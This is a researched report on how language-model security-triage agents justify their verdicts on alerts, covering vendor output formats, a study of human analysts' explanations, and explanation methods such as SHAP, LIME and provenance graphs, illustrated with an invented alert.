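# Explanations and evidence attached to language-model verdicts on security alerts

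## What a model attaches to its verdict on an alert

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, accounts and networks for attacks. Detection tools send the team alerts, which are notices that some recorded activity matches a suspicious pattern, such as one account logging in from two distant cities within an hour or a word processor starting a command shell. Alerts and the logs behind them go into a SIEM (security information and event management system), a searchable store that collects records from across the organisation. Someone then has to give each alert a triage verdict, which is the decision to close it as benign or escalate it to a human investigator.

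Language models now make many of these decisions. The security company CrowdStrike (2025) launched an agent for this in February 2025, and in June 2026 Google reported that its agent had investigated more than 5 million alerts, according to TechInformed. The model supplies a justification with each verdict, which consists of some text, usually some evidence, and often a score for how likely the verdict is to be right. A SOC that cannot rely on the justification has to repeat the investigation or accept the verdict without checking it.

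Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, describe a SOC that handles nearly a million events in a quarter, and estimate that an analyst spends about an hour on a single detection. Analysts spend most of that time on harmless activity, though the detection rule has often worked as intended. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and followed up with a qualitative study of 21. Their participants attributed most so-called false positives to benign triggers, which are true alarms caused by legitimate behaviour in the organisation. To dismiss a benign trigger, an analyst or a model needs local facts, such as which jobs run on a server at night. The alert rarely contains these facts, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

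The two possible verdicts carry different risks. If a model escalates a harmless alert, an analyst loses some time and corrects the mistake. If it closes an alert that was part of a real attack (a false dismissal), the mistake may go uncorrected, because a closed alert may receive no further review, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) note in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), triage models closed about 90% of the false alarms, cutting them from 32.7 a day to about 3. But the same models also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detection stage had caught, which the length of the queue alone would not show.

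### From alert to verdict

In most triage systems, the model first receives the alert's main fields: the rule that fired, the time, the machine, the account and the command. The system then searches the SIEM for surrounding activity, checks threat intelligence (external databases of addresses and files known from earlier attacks), and adds the results to the model's input. The model may request more searches before it generates a verdict and the accompanying text.

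Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes a typical case. The agent waits five minutes by default so that late events can reach the store, then investigates for about a minute on average and 20 minutes at most. It first checks the alert's own details and metadata, and ends the investigation there if they suggest low risk. Otherwise it looks up indicators, reconstructs which process started which, and plans further searches based on what it finds. The early exit matters to anyone who later reads the justification, because a verdict from the first stage rests on little besides the alert.

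Systems also differ in whether the model picks the evidence. In Google's design, the model generates new search plans as it goes. The security team at the software company Elastic instead uses ordinary software to run a fixed set of queries across more than 20 data sources and pass the results to the model as a note. If the first model does not close the alert, specialised agents add facts to a shared case file but are instructed not to give a verdict. A final agent, which cannot query the logs, then judges the alert from that file alone. Elastic chose this design to keep the verdict tied to evidence already in the case, but it means the system does not run searches that nobody thought to include.

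### FIN-BK-02, an invented alert

In this invented example, PowerShell, the scripting tool built into Windows, runs at 02:14 on the server FIN-BK-02 under the account svc-backup and downloads a file from an outside address. A detection rule fires, and the model closes the alert as a nightly backup job with a confidence of 0.92. It cites three records: E1, the log entry for the process start; E2, the entry for a scheduled task; and E3, a change ticket, which administrators use to register a planned change to a system. It also links a search for other traffic to that address, which found none.

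The explanation is plausible, since backups run at night under accounts like this one and administrators script downloads. But an intruder who had taken over svc-backup could produce much the same alert, and would have good reason to act during the backup window.

### The four attachments

The **rationale** is the natural-language text that gives reasons for the verdict. To explain why it closed the FIN-BK-02 alert, a model might write in a sentence or two that the download is part of the nightly backup, which a scheduled task starts and a change ticket covers. The rationale may be separate from the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which a model generates before its verdict. Khanna and colleagues use the trace itself as the explanation, so the reasons come before the verdict. Elastic requires the verdict on the first line of the response and a one-line reason below it, so its analysts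 read a reason that the model wrote after giving the verdict, even if it also reasoned beforehand.

**Cited records** are the log entries that the rationale lists as support for the verdict, ideally by unique identifier so that a reader who doubts a statement can check the entry. E1 and E2 are machine records from the server. E3 is weaker support because a person typed it, and it records an intention to change something, not what happened at 02:14.

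The **confidence score** is a number meant to show how likely the verdict is to be right. Taken literally, a score of 0.92 means that about 92 of every 100 verdicts with that score are correct. Some systems use a scale from 1 to 100, and others use only words such as "high" and "low".

A **linked query** is the stored search that produced a piece of evidence, which a reader can run again. It shows where the system looked, over which period, and what it found. When a search finds nothing, there is no record to cite, so the query is the only support for the statement that FIN-BK-02 had no other traffic to the outside address.

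### What products and research systems put out

Google's product is the easiest to check because Google publishes the format in which it stores investigations. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* reference for finished investigations includes fields for a verdict, a confidence score from 1 to 100, a summary and a list of steps. Its *REST Resource* reference for investigation steps has fields for citations, each a piece of text with a link, and for the query's code, time range and number of results. The empty search in the FIN-BK-02 case would therefore be recorded with its query, its time range and a result count of zero.

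Microsoft documents a different combination of explanation and evidence for its agent in Defender, which handles reported phishing mail and, in preview, some cloud and identity alerts. Analysts get a written rationale, a graph of the decision and a card with the key evidence. The documentation does not describe a confidence score. It calls the evidence on the card "incriminating", which fits alerts the agent leaves open better than those it resolves as false alarms. For a false alarm, the reader needs to see what cleared the activity.

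Splunk, which sells a widely used SIEM, shows analysts a panel with a summary, a justification, the tools, the evidence and the detailed steps of the analysis. Splunk says analysts can also ask the assistant which search it ran. Dropzone AI, a smaller vendor, describes its product's interface in *Investigation*. The interface lists an outcome, a conclusion, findings and evidence that a customer can retrieve by number, again with no field for confidence.

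CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC* lists four outputs: a verdict, a confidence score, a recommendation and an explanation. The company's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* describes the score as "calibrated", meaning that it should match the observed rate of correct verdicts. CrowdStrike also advertises a decision accuracy above 98%, which a footnote defines as the share of verdicts that match those of the company's own expert analysts. Under this definition, an error that the model and the analysts share counts as a success. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of the explanations.

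| System | Text | Records | Confidence | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Summary | Citations with links | 1 to 100 | Query, period and result count for each step |
| Microsoft | Rationale and decision graph | Key evidence on a card | None described | Steps under "agent activity" |
| CrowdStrike | Explanation | Traceable to source data, by the company's account | Score | No query field described |
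| Splunk | Summary and justification | Evidence field | No field in the panel | On request, and in the analysis details |
| Elastic | One-line reason and short report | Notes and comments in the case | High or low | Fixed queries, with results in a note |
| Dropzone AI | Conclusion and findings | Evidence retrievable by number | No field | No separate field |

These are the vendors' descriptions. A documented field for citations shows that the product has a place to put them, but not that the model fills it correctly. The same caution applies to Corelight (2026), a network-security company that says its agent exposes every step, query and piece of evidence behind a conclusion, and contrasts this with products that hide them.

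Research systems have a similar range. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) requires a verdict, a brief rationale grounded in the evidence the system has fetched, and a list of the users, addresses and files involved, but no confidence score. AIDA, the multi-agent system of Tsegai and colleagues, attaches cited entries and a confidence between 0 and 1 to each proposed verdict. Khanna and colleagues print a complete example, in which a sensor had flagged a PowerPoint process for process injection, a technique for hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program. According to the model's trace, a standard Windows service had started PowerPoint in the usual way and the pattern was common. The model labelled the detection benign, which was correct. A second model, trained to judge whether such verdicts are right, gave the verdict a score of 0.99, which the researchers say is high enough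 to close the alert automatically. The example has a rationale and a score but no linked query, because the model worked only from the fields of the detection.

The coarser the verdict, the more the attachments have to explain. Google's format has only "true positive" and "false positive", so a benign trigger like the supposed backup job on FIN-BK-02 gets the same label as a rule that misfired, and only the text can distinguish them. Splunk has separate labels for "benign positive" and "needs review". The agent in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) can return "uncertain" or send an alert back for more data, though the experiment allowed this loop to run only twice. Wei and colleagues also have a category for insufficient evidence, but they put it under "non-actionable" with the alerts that turned out to be harmless, so a program that reads only the top-level verdict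 would treat both the same way.

### Three readers

On product pages, the intended reader of these explanations is usually the analyst on shift, who opens an escalated case, reads the summary and decides what to do next, often within minutes. The rationale saves the most time here, and the analyst can use the cited records and linked queries for a spot check. Analysts can also review closed alerts, but they have to look for them.

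Software often acts on the verdict before a person sees it. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* gives sample rules that send a false positive with high confidence to a "Close Alert" action and one with low or medium confidence to an analyst. Elastic's software checks the first line of the model's response for a fixed pattern and closes the alert if it finds a false positive with high confidence. Splunk's documentation says the agent never changes a field on the analyst's behalf, but it also describes a setting that lets the agent close findings it identifies as benign positives. Whether a person sees a closure therefore depends on configuration as much as on the product.

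Rules of this kind use only the verdict and the score, so a rule like Google's would not detect that E3 is weak support. A stricter threshold helps somewhat. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a policy allowed a model to close an alert only at a confidence of 0.9 or more and a risk score below 0.9. For one of the models, this brought back 6 of the 17 attacks that had vanished from the queue but added 4.6 false alarms a day. FIN-BK-02, with a confidence of 0.92, would meet the policy's confidence requirement.

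The auditor reviews the verdict months later, perhaps because an attacker turned out to have been in the network all along or because a regulator asked. According to MSSP Alert's *SOC triage is breaking down. Corelight targets it with explainable AI*, part of Corelight's sales case is that a team should be able to defend a decision in an incident review or a compliance check. The auditor needs the evidence trail, which is the ordered record of queries, results, cited records and intermediate decisions behind the verdict. Microsoft writes its agent's decisions to audit logs, and Elastic leaves a reason code and a note on every alert its software closes. In Google's product, an administrator has to turn on audit logging.

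If a SOC runs rules like Google's or Elastic's and counts 0.92 as high confidence, software closes the FIN-BK-02 alert within minutes of the download. The rationale, the three records and the search that found nothing remain in the store, and the auditor may be the first person to read them.

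## What makes a justification good, and how well human analysts do

A reviewer of the closed FIN-BK-02 alert can ask four separate questions. Was it correct to close the alert? Are the facts in the rationale true? Would those facts, if true, be enough to justify closing it? Did the model close it for the reasons it gave? The third question concerns sufficiency, the degree to which the cited evidence supports the verdict, and the fourth concerns faithfulness, the degree to which the rationale names what caused the verdict. A justification can have any one of these properties and lack another, as some variants of the alert show.

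### How the four properties come apart

Suppose an intruder has taken over svc-backup and altered the script that the nightly task runs. The three records the model cited are still genuine, since the process started, the task exists, and an administrator filed the ticket. But the records would look the same if nobody had touched the script, so they can't show whether the activity was a backup or an attack, and the model was wrong to close the alert because of them.

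Evidence for closing an alert is strong when it is much more common in harmless cases than in attacks, however few records the model cites. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 alerts like this one, 10 are attacks. A matching task and ticket exist for 900 of the 990 harmless alerts and for 8 of the 10 attacks, because intruders choose accounts whose routine work hides their activity. Of the 908 alerts with both records, 8 are attacks, so finding the records lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.9%. Suppose the model instead checks the downloaded file's hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, against the releases of the company that makes the backup software. If 900 of the harmless alerts pass this check but only one attack in a thousand does, an alert that passes has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of being an attack.

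The same problem affects evidence for escalating. *HESP* (2026), a paper on triage agents, describes a jump in failed logins and errors on a group of web servers. An attacker trying stolen passwords could be responsible, but the jump has four other possible causes, including an authorised security scan and an administration page left open to the internet. A threat-intelligence lookup may label the main source address malicious, but three of the five causes would produce that result. A single query of the administration page's configuration would settle whether that page is the cause, but only if an investigator thinks to run it.

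How much evidence is enough also depends on the verdict. In AIDA, Tsegai and colleagues use a separate judging agent that requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, because a closed alert may get no second look. By contrast, the five simpler agent designs they tested ran about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, and four of the five retrieved fewer records before closing.

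A model can also reach the right verdict for a wrong reason. Suppose it misreads the record and closes the FIN-BK-02 alert because the file's hash supposedly matches a release of the backup software, when the file is a harmless update for the server's monitoring software. The mistake does no damage that night. But an engineer who trusts the rationale may write a rule that exempts backup downloads on this server, which would not stop the false alarm and would leave other traffic unexamined.

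Models also often reach correct verdicts through flawed reasoning in a related task, finding vulnerabilities in source code. In an example from Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, a model correctly reported that a program uses memory after releasing it, but blamed the wrong line because it believed an outdated comment. They report that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but their detailed results don't clearly support that figure. Two experts found unverifiable claims in 19% to 34% of responses, depending on the model, and the error rate of about 60% applies to claims from outside knowledge, which only one of the four models made often. Flaws were as common behind correct verdicts as behind wrong ones, so a correct verdict is poor evidence of sound reasoning. *Beyond True or False* (2026) reports a similar gap between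 verdicts and reasoning across ten models. One small model flagged over 80% of the vulnerable code but gave sound reasoning for less than 10% of it.

*OrgForge-IT* (2026), a synthetic test of detecting insider threats, provides comparable evidence from security investigations. All ten models recognised that an attacker had tricked an employee by phone, but only two worked out that the account holder was the victim and not the culprit. An investigator who started from the other eight models' explanations would suspect the wrong person.

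A sound argument may also have played no part in the decision. Suppose the download really is backup software, the hash matches, and the model correctly cites the match when it closes the alert. If someone then changes only the account's name, from one containing "backup" to svc-report, and the model escalates, the name decided the original verdict even though the rationale didn't mention it. Researchers test faithfulness by altering inputs in roughly this way. An auditor who checks every cited fact will find nothing wrong, and the next intruder to create an account with "backup" in its name may get through. A rationale that cited the account's name would be faithful, but the name is a bad reason to close the alert.

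A good justification can accompany a wrong verdict. If attackers had tampered with the software maker's own release, the hash would still match, and most reviewers would accept the match as enough to close the alert, which would be a false dismissal.

| Variant of the FIN-BK-02 alert | Verdict correct | Facts true | Facts sufficient | Rationale faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder alters the backup script; model cites the task and ticket | No | Yes | No | Yes |
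| Model mistakes a monitoring update for backup software | Yes | No | Yes, if they were true | Yes |
| Hash matches, but the account's name decided the verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attackers tampered with the software maker's release | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What twelve analysts wrote

Before holding a model to all four criteria, we should know how often people meet them. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese searched 257 documents for studies that had asked SOC staff to explain their triage decisions. They found only one, in which four participants chose from prepared answers, so they ran their own study.

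In April 2025, 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe each judged six cases that researchers had taken from the SOC's real alerts from some weeks earlier. The analysts could use their usual SIEM and the asset database, which records what each machine is for, but not AI. They had 30 minutes to mark all six alarms as true or false and write an explanation for each in their own words.

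Three researchers graded the explanations. They counted a blank or a remark such as "no time" as missing, and never accepted an explanation attached to a wrong classification. For the rest, they asked whether the text showed an understanding of why the alarm deserved its label, and whether another analyst could use it. They usually accepted an explanation that met either criterion. They rejected "This is suspicious" because it applies to any true alarm. The graders agreed on 82% of their initial codes, and the one with inside knowledge of the SOC made the final decisions.

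The analysts classified the alarm correctly in 60 of 72 decisions. They explained 22 of these correctly, gave a wrong or vague explanation for 35, and left 3 unexplained. They misclassified or skipped the other 12.

Analysts gave both a correct classification and a correct explanation in 31% of the 72 decisions. Of the 60 correct classifications, 37% had a correct explanation, or 39% (22 of 57) if the three without any explanation are left out. The abstract presents the 39% as the share of all explanations provided, but the 57 don't include nine explanations that analysts wrote for wrong classifications. Including those nine lowers the share to 33%. The results for the individual cases add up to 23 correct explanations, not 22, which would raise each percentage by a point or two. The 31% is the best figure to compare with a model's results because it counts wrong verdicts and missing explanations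 as failures.

| What set off the alarm | What had happened | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port scan inside the network | The company's own scheduled vulnerability scan | 12 | 8 |
| Outbound traffic from developers' machines | A firewall rule expressly allowed it | 11 | 1 |
| Connection to an attacker's control server | A real threat, which security tools blocked | 9 | 5 |
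| More than 31,000 web events | Windows checking its internet connection | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated transmissions inside the network | An unstable Wi-Fi connection | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious PowerShell script | A real threat, which security software quarantined | 10 | 4 |

The vulnerability scan was easiest to explain because the asset database identified the source as the scanner, and that fact alone settled the verdict. In the developer case, 11 analysts recognised a false alarm, but only one gave a reason the graders accepted, "developer test", and one grader had initially rejected it as too vague. Another analyst wrote "download Ubuntu" (Ubuntu is a version of Linux). That SOC investigates software downloads, so this reason, though not exactly false, pointed towards the opposite verdict.

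Other explanations were true but insufficient. For the PowerShell script, some analysts wrote that the security software had recognised it as malicious, which is true of anything the software flags. For the connection to the control server, some repeated the alarm's name or pasted text from the SIEM. The researchers label the Windows case a false alarm, but in a footnote they call it a true alarm and write that this machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the nine verdicts counted as correct were wrong.

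Neither confidence nor experience predicted good explanations. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning, while another who rated their own SOC skills as low wrote several usable explanations. An analyst who finished in 18 minutes was highly confident but hadn't looked at the alerts' detailed fields. Moosmann and colleagues report that their three best performers compared several log fields and checked the SIEM against the asset database. But two of those three gave only two correct explanations each, fewer than a participant outside the group, so these habits may have helped more with verdicts than with explanations. These are observations about individuals, and a sample of 12 can't rule out a modest effect of experience.

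The conditions probably made the analysts look worse than they are. They had only five minutes per case, which most of them said was short, and they worked alone, although 92% said they normally consult colleagues when unsure. The researchers chose the cases by hand, studied one SOC, and do not claim that the results apply to others. They attribute many of the correct verdicts to intuition but concede that some analysts may have known the reason and expressed it badly. The grades are evidence of whether the written reasons were true and sufficient, but the study didn't test whether those reasons had led the analysts to their verdicts.

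### Structure, habit and memory

If analysts often stop at the first plausible fact, a fixed order of questions might help. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, worked with senior analysts at a commercial SOC to divide an investigation into four stages. The analyst first asks whether the alert is relevant, for instance by considering how specific the detection rule is. The analyst then looks at related alerts, then at context such as logs and the role of the target machine, and finally at evidence of an attack and of whether it succeeded. Ten junior analysts, five with the structure and five without, judged 80 alerts each.

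The researchers scored the answers on 50 alerts that a more senior analyst had labelled. Accuracy was 92% with the structure and 82% without. The whole difference came from fewer false dismissals. Analysts with the structure were right on 88.6% of the alerts that deserved escalation, compared with 65.9% for the others, while both groups were right on 94.6% of the harmless alerts. But the researchers put the first five recruits in the structured group and gave them extra training, which may account for some of the gain.

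The analysts' written reasons show how one of the false dismissals happened. An analyst without the structure closed an alert about a connection to an attacker's server because the connection contained only 10 packets, which was "below 50". The packet count was right, but the threshold came from a rule of thumb about password-guessing attacks and didn't apply to this kind of alert. A SOC that recorded only the verdict would not have known what reasoning to correct.

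In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) observed what first-line analysts look at when nobody gives them a structure. Five analysts thought aloud through 400 investigations. They considered context in 97% of them, evidence of an attack in 58%, the relevance of the alert in 53%, and related alerts in 48%. They were more thorough with real attacks, considering attack evidence in 89% of those investigations and relevance in 80%.

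A short investigation can still be a good one. In 24 cases the analysts cited a "404" reply, which means the requested page didn't exist, as a direct reason to dismiss the alert. If a download failed, that fact alone may be enough. In 22% of investigations the analysts recalled something about related alerts, often that this kind was common, but the researchers saw only one case of an analyst looking up how often an alert had fired before. Such memories may be accurate, but they are harder to assess because they leave no record for a later reader to check.

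The researchers then added a panel to the SIEM that listed the four stages and offered ready-made searches. Four other analysts used it for 36 investigations. They considered relevance in every investigation and related alerts in 89%, and took fewer steps on real attacks. This part of the study measured what the analysts collected, not whether their verdicts or explanations improved.

### The human standard or a higher one

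These results lend some support to judging models by the same standard as people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of automated decisions overestimate how transparent people are. They think software should have to give the kind of reasons people use to justify their actions, but not an account of its inner workings. Young (2022) reports a related suggestion from the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that people demand more explanation from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions.

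Human explanations can be unfaithful. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs. The experimenters secretly swapped the pictures and asked participants to justify their choice. Most didn't notice, and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. In a draft report, the US standards institute NIST called people's explanations of their own judgements "largely unreliable" (quoted in Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'*, 2020).

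A SOC that rejects a model because its explanations are imperfect leaves the work to analysts who, in Moosmann's study, gave both a correct verdict and a correct explanation less than a third of the time. If a model did better on the same alerts under the same grading, its remaining failures would be a weak reason to reject it. The study doesn't include this comparison because participants could not use AI.

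Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* separates the double standard argument into two premises, that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers and that, if so, it is a mistake to ask for more transparency from AI. Even if the first premise is true, the second is doubtful in a SOC, because a model's errors spread differently from analysts' errors. Analysts have different habits, and no case misled all twelve in Moosmann's study. A SOC may send every alert to the same model, so a bad reason can recur whenever the pattern does. Hu and colleagues found this kind of repetition in code analysis, where models made identical reasoning mistakes on safe functions and their patched variants. An attacker who discovers a pattern that gets alerts closed can use it repeatedly.

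Peters gives a different reason for asking more of machines. People who explain a decision often hold themselves to the explanation afterwards, which makes them more predictable. An analyst who tells colleagues that developer traffic is acceptable under a certain firewall rule is likely to look for that rule next time, and colleagues can object if the analyst doesn't. Peters argues that AI explanation systems lack this self-regulation, but his main examples are separate programs that explain an opaque classifier. A SOC would have to test whether a language model's stated reasons constrain its later verdicts.

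Many practitioners already hold models to a higher standard. Most of the 25 SOC practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) valued language models for repetitive work such as reporting, but a majority rejected them for core security decisions, including detection and incident analysis. These views are evidence of distrust, but they don't show whether models deserve it.

Models should probably be held to a different standard for each property. For verdicts, the fair comparison is how many attacks people and models each dismiss on the same alerts. For the truth of cited facts, models should have to do better than people, because software can easily attach a record's identifier to every statement, while an analyst with five minutes can't. For sufficiency, the benchmark should be analysts who work through a structure like the one Kersten and colleagues tested, since unaided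 analysts wrongly closed about a third of the alerts that deserved escalation. These studies provide no usable human benchmark for faithfulness, but a SOC can test a model by rerunning it on an altered alert, which it can't do with an analyst who remembers the original.

Moosmann's graders were satisfied with "developer test", and they might also have been satisfied with "backup job" for the FIN-BK-02 alert, provided it was true. A system that closes the alert without human review should also have to check the file.

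## Explaining intrusion detectors before language models

SOCs needed explanations for alerts long before language models wrote them. Many older detectors run on signature rules, which are patterns that people write by hand. The rule itself explains the alert, because an analyst who opens it sees everything that went into the decision. *Towards XAI in the SOC* (Eriksson and Grov, 2022) includes a rule written for Suricata, a widely used open-source detection engine. The rule fires when a single address sends more than 50 connection requests within a second, which suggests that someone is scanning the network for open ports.

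That makes the explanation faithful, but it's often insufficient. The scheduled vulnerability scan in Moosmann's study could match this rule just as well as an intruder's scan. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools record the programs, files and connections on each machine and match them against rules describing known attacker behaviour. In *Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems* (Hassan, Bates and Marino, 2020), Symantec's EDR tool raised 58,096 alerts on 34 machines during a period of simulated attacks, and only 1,104 (1.9%) belonged to an attack. One common rule looks for deleted files because intruders delete files to cover their tracks, but ordinary users also delete files.

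Rules also miss attacks that nobody has described yet. Learned detectors are meant to fill this gap by finding patterns in examples of past activity, but their verdicts don't come with a rule that explains them. Eriksson and Grov trained a neural network that outputs a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as malicious. They cite an earlier study in which an analyst lost trust in a tool that showed only its score. Researchers responded by developing methods to determine, after the fact, what a score depended on.

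### Dividing a score among features

A feature is one measured property of the input, such as the hour or the destination address. Feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to a single prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known method, SHAP. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's score as the payout.

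Suppose a learned detector had scored the FIN-BK-02 alert on two features: the time, 02:14, and an outside address that the server had never contacted before. Without either feature, the detector gives a base score of 0.10. It gives 0.30 with only the time, 0.40 with only the address, and 0.90 with both.

The hour's contribution depends on whether it is added before or after the address. If it is added first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, a gain of 0.20. If it is added second, it raises the score from 0.40 to 0.90, a gain of 0.50. Its Shapley value is the average of the two gains, 0.35. The address adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.45. The two values add up to 0.80, the difference between the base score of 0.10 and the full score of 0.90.

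For n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ ( s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where S is a set of other features, s is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the model's expected score when it knows only the features in S. The sum runs over every possible S, including the empty set. The right-hand bracket is what feature i adds when it joins S. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, both fractions are ½, so the hour receives ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.35.

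Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way to divide a score into a sum of shares that meets three conditions. The base score and the shares must add up to the prediction. A missing feature's share must be zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its share must not fall.

The shares don't show how much of the effect comes from combining features. The hour alone adds 0.20 and the address alone adds 0.30, but together they add 0.80. SHAP splits the extra 0.30 evenly between them, which gives shares of 0.35 and 0.45. An analyst who sees only those shares can't tell that a new address at night adds far more than either fact alone.

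Real detectors have too many features for the full calculation. Twenty features form more than a million sets, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known. SHAP software therefore usually works from a sample of sets. Most detectors also can't run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from other records, often assuming that features vary independently, which they rarely do in security data. The software may pair a web browser's name with a PowerShell command, and the detector's score for this impossible event then affects the explanation.

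### Approximating the detector near one alert

LIME takes a different route to similar numbers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. LIME makes many altered copies of the input by removing features at random, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model g to the original model's scores f by minimising

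Σ π(z) × ( f(z) − g(z) )²

over the altered copies z, where the weight π(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the original. A limit on the number of features keeps the result short. The coefficients of this substitute model, or local surrogate, are the explanation.

LIME and SHAP can give different results for the same detector. Suppose the intact FIN-BK-02 alert has a weight of 1, each version with one feature removed has a weight of ½, and the version with neither feature has a weight of ¼. The best-fitting linear model then assigns 0.40 to the hour and 0.50 to the address, and predicts a score of 0.87 for the alert instead of the detector's actual 0.90. These numbers depend on the weights chosen. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's developers chose its weighting by judgement, and derive the weighting that makes the same regression return Shapley values.

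These approximations can still reveal a model that is right for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was 94% accurate on messages it hadn't seen. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A detector that closes alerts because an account's name contains "backup" has a similar fault, and testing its accuracy on old alerts might not expose it.

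Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained. Guo, Mu and colleagues (*LEMNA*, 2018) argue that such non-linearity is normal in security, and that LIME is also wrong there to treat features as independent. For instance, a byte of program code means little without the bytes around it.

LEMNA changes the surrogate in two ways. It fits a mixture of several linear models and takes the explanation from the one that best matches the detector near the input. It also limits how much the weights of adjacent features can differ, a method called fused lasso, so that they tend to appear in the explanation together. In a product review, this would pick out "not worth the price" where a method that treats words separately might pick out only "not". The limit helps with sequences such as program code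 but does less for a table of alert fields, where adjacent columns may be unrelated, and Guo and colleagues loosened it for such data.

### What would have changed the verdict

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. *An Explainable AI-Based Alert Triage Framework for Security Operations Centres* (Poinkar and Kazi, 2026) presents *ExTriage*, a system that searches for the smallest such change that alters fewer than five features and follows the rules of network protocols. A template then turns the result into a sentence saying that the alert would have had a lower severity if one value had been different. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) combines counterfactual explanations with Shapley values, which it uses to find the features that count for and against a classification.

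A sentence like this is easier to read than a list of weights, but several may be true at once. Suppose the detector for FIN-BK-02 raises an alert above 0.5, and that an ordinary value has the same effect as a missing one. A familiar address would have lowered the score to 0.30 and an ordinary hour to 0.40, so either change would have prevented the alert. Both explanations describe the detector correctly, but they don't help an analyst decide whether the file is malicious, because malware can also arrive at an ordinary hour. An intruder who saw the explanation about the hour would know to wait until morning to avoid the alert.

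### Following the chain of events

Provenance graphs show the activity behind an alert rather than explain the model's decision. Software builds them from system logs by linking each process to the process that started it, the files it read or wrote, and the network addresses it contacted. An analyst can trace backwards from an alert to its origin and forwards to its effects.

*NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates the benefit with two alerts that look almost the same. In each, a program makes an unusual connection to another machine on the network. In one case, an employee had downloaded the WannaCry ransomware disguised as a PDF reader. In the other, a technician had run a diagnostic script from the company's own software store. The connections alone would not distinguish the two cases, but the events before and after them do.

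Their system, NoDoze, finds the suspicious part of a graph by looking for rare events. For each step, it compares how often that exact event has happened in the organisation with how often the same program has taken the same kind of action on any target. It combines these frequencies along each path, so paths with very rare steps stand out. In the ransomware case, the Windows print service started a program that read and wrote many files, which had never happened there before. NoDoze kept the most unusual paths and cut the graph from 5,948 nodes to 19, few enough for an analyst to read.

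Hassan and colleagues tested NoDoze on 364 alerts, 50 of which came from simulated attacks. It removed 84% of the false alarms without losing an attack. But they used these same alerts to choose a cut-off that kept all 50 attacks, so the result doesn't establish that the cut-off would be as safe on new alerts. The short graphs preserved the attack's main chain in nine of ten detailed cases. In the tenth, the chain was longer than the system's limit and NoDoze lost part of it. Rarity is also an imperfect sign of malice, because an intruder who sticks to routine administrative steps leaves a path that looks common.

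Hassan and colleagues' second system, RapSheet, links whole alerts to one another. The full graph of one simulated attack had 1,541 nodes, too many for an analyst to take in at a glance, but only 26 of its links were alerts. RapSheet keeps those alerts and the causal connections between them, and scores sequences higher if they follow the usual order of an attack, from first entry to theft or damage.

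A causal chain could resolve the hardest variant of the FIN-BK-02 alert, in which an intruder has altered the backup script. A graph that covered enough earlier activity would show which process last wrote to the script, and perhaps the remote login that led to that process.

The logs may not reach back that far. By default, Symantec's tool kept 1 GB of events on each machine, enough for a few days or perhaps a week, before it deleted the oldest. RapSheet reduces storage by up to 87% by keeping only the events it needs to connect present and future alerts. Most provenance research uses detailed Linux logs, but FIN-BK-02 runs Windows. Liu, Inam and colleagues (2026), in *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry*, report that Windows graphs are much noisier and that commercial EDR tools make tracing harder because they record less detail, though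 they present a way to recover the graphs. Provenance-based triage can also be slow, taking more than a minute per alert, according to Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024) in *Carbon Filter*.

### How researchers tested the explanations

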